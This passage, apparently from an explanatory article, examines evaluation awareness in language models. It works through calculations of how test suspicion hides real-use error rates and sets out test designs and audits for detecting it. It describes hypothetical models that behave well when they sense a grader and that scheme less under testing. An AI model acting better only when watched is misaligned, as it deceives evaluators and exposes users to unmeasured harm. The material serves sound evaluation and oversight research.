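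In the main experiment, models ordered to report hints did so every time. But in a smaller set of trials without any hints, models given this order still reported one 68% of the time. The models also nearly always admitted noticing a hint when later asked directly, but this might partly reflect a tendency to agree.

Telling models that they are being observed can change how they write, even if it does not make them more open. For *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates between copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious. The range of vocabulary grew by about 25% over a debate when the instructions said that people were monitoring and evaluating it, and by 18% when the instructions described an audience that was not monitoring. Messages were longest with the non-monitoring audience. The study measured only style, and the instructions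 differed in several words, any of which could have affected the vocabulary.

### From test results to real use

Suppose a model makes a harmful error in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and 6% when it does not. It suspects a test in 80% of tests and 5% of real use. The error rates are then

tests: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 6% = 2%

real use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 6% = 5.75%

The model makes almost three times as many errors in real use as in tests. If a regulator allowed an error rate of at most 3%, the model would pass the test but exceed the limit in real use.

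The gap is the difference in how often the model suspects a test (75 percentage points) multiplied by the difference that suspicion makes to its behaviour (5 points), or 3.75 points. If either difference is zero, there is no gap. For example, the results of a model that recognises every test are still a good guide if suspicion doesn't change how it behaves.

Better recognition can also make a model look safer when nothing else has changed:

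| Tests in which the model suspects a test | Errors in tests | Errors in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.75% | 5.75% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 5.75% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 5.75% |
| 96% | 1.2% | 5.75% |

Testers can recover the true error rate by excluding tests in which the model mentions its suspicion only if the model always mentions it. For example, if the model suspects a test in 80 of 100 tests but mentions this in only 40, excluding those 40 leaves 60. In 40 of the remaining tests, the model has an unmentioned suspicion and an error rate of 1%. In the other 20, it has no suspicion and an error rate of 6%. The combined error rate is about 2.7%, less than half the true rate in real use.

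All these calculations hold only if suspicion causes the difference in error rates. Suppose instead that the model errs in 1% of cases with an obvious danger and 6% of cases with a subtle one, whether or not it suspects a test. Obvious dangers make up 80% of cases in both tests and real use, but they look artificial in tests, so the model mentions a test in those cases. Testers would see the same error rates as before, 1% when the model mentions a test and 6% when it doesn't, but the error rate in real use would be 2%, the same as the overall rate in tests. The gap between DeepSeek's 24% and 39% therefore cannot be used in the formula to predict how the model would behave in a real laboratory or kitchen.

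### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Most large experiments have failed to find moral licensing in people. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) ran a similar experiment on eight small open-weight models, with one to nine billion parameters each, using a set of test questions called MoralLedger. In one question, the model plays Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Before choosing, the model reads about something good, bad or neutral that Alex did earlier, unrelated to the money.

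A good history usually made the models more likely to choose the moral option. Choices after good and bad histories differed significantly in five of the eight models. The largest difference was 15.4 percentage points, in Google's Gemma 2 9B, and the smallest was 0.1. Bad histories usually had less effect than good ones.

This is consistency rather than licensing, but it need not have the same cause as consistency in people. A character did the good deed, and the model itself had done nothing that could earn it credit or change its view of itself. A program trained to continue text will tend to make a kind character act kindly. Some of the effect may also come simply from a good deed appearing in the text, whoever did it. When La Cava and Tagarelli attributed the history to somebody other than Alex, the effect shrank in four models, but the history still shifted choices in three.

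The motives that explain how people react to a watcher also fit language models poorly. A language model retains nothing between conversations unless its developer adds a memory, so it cannot build a reputation by behaving well. Punishment works differently too, because training changes the model itself, whereas a fine gives a person a reason to act differently without changing them.

Training can produce something like awareness of being watched. Li and colleagues cite a report in which Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

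A model trained to please a grader, even when its users or developers would prefer something else, might learn to behave well when it sees signs of a grader and differently when it sees none. It would then resemble the child who takes the nun's note to mean that nobody is watching the cookies. The rise in mentions of tests does not show that this happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a model can mention tests more often without behaving differently.

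### Designing tests for automated systems

In one respect, language models are easier to experiment on than children, who remember earlier trials. A tester can give identical copies of a model the same task a thousand times, with and without a warning, and no copy will remember the other runs.

Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently under test by running each test in several versions. One prompt doesn't mention testing, a second states that a grader will assess the answer, and a third states that the situation is real. The third is needed because without it, the models Nayan and colleagues tested would have seemed to respond specifically to a grader. A fourth version with an irrelevant extra sentence would help show whether any addition changes the answers. If the true error rates were 6% without the grader warning and 1% with it, about 210 cases in each version would give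 an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Similar results in every version are reassuring but not conclusive. A model may still treat an obviously artificial task as a test when it is labelled "this is real", just as a child may doubt a note about God.

Testers also need to know how much results vary by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends comparing two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, where any difference should be due to chance. A model with a true error rate of 2% will average ten errors in 500 cases, but two runs will differ by seven or more errors about one time in seven. A tester who has not made this comparison might mistake such a gap for an effect of the warning.

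Realistic tests give a model fewer signs of testing to respond to. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks first, as in an ordinary working shift. Realism also means using the model as its customers will. Across the six models, unsafe actions rose from 14% when the model answered a question about an imagined robot to 47% when it controlled the simulated arm. The rate for DeepSeek's model rose from 2% to 80%, while the three models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed no measurable increase. Since models suspected tests less often in the step-by-step versions, a chat test could have misled a robot maker for reasons that had little to do with evaluation awareness.

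A model's test results can depend on its settings as much as on the task. Kaplan trained a small open-weight model on medical advice that was partly harmful, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests or chose to expand its own resources. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. This decline was as clear on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, which suggests that evaluation awareness was not hiding it. Businesses often turn reasoning down to save money, so Kaplan advises testing with it both on and off.

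However realistic the test, developers also need to check real use, as the West Virginia engineers did with Volkswagen's cars. They can have reviewers check a random sample of past conversations for errors. Hospital staff can see an auditor on the ward, but a later review of stored records gives the model no sign at the time that it is being watched. In the worked example, reviewing 500 records would give an estimated error rate of about 5.75%, plus or minus 2 points, which is enough to show that the test figure of 2% was too low. The reviewers would have to compare similar tasks in testing and real use, since real users mostly ask for harmless things.

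Sampling real use is a poor way to find rare failures. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Conversations can also contain medical or family secrets, so developers should get users' consent and limit who reads them. A review finds a dangerous action only after it has happened, so developers still need tests before release.

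Running a recognisable test more often does not show how a system behaves in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a score averaged over tests and real use cannot reveal a difference between the two. If both settings count equally, a model that shows some behaviour in every test and never in real use scores 50%, and so does a model that shows it half the time in both. Telling these models apart requires a separate figure for each setting.

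Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore recommend limiting claims to the conditions tested. If a model does something dangerous in a test, the claim that it can do so holds whether or not it detected the test. A claim about how often it will do so in real use is weaker, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit may be wrong. In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, under a limit of 10%. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

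An honest report on the model in the worked example would present the 2% error rate as applying only to the test cases, and would add that the model appeared to suspect a test in 80% of those cases. Sometimes even a claim this limited may be too strong. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give any assessment of one leading model's alignment, because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer considered the results reliable.
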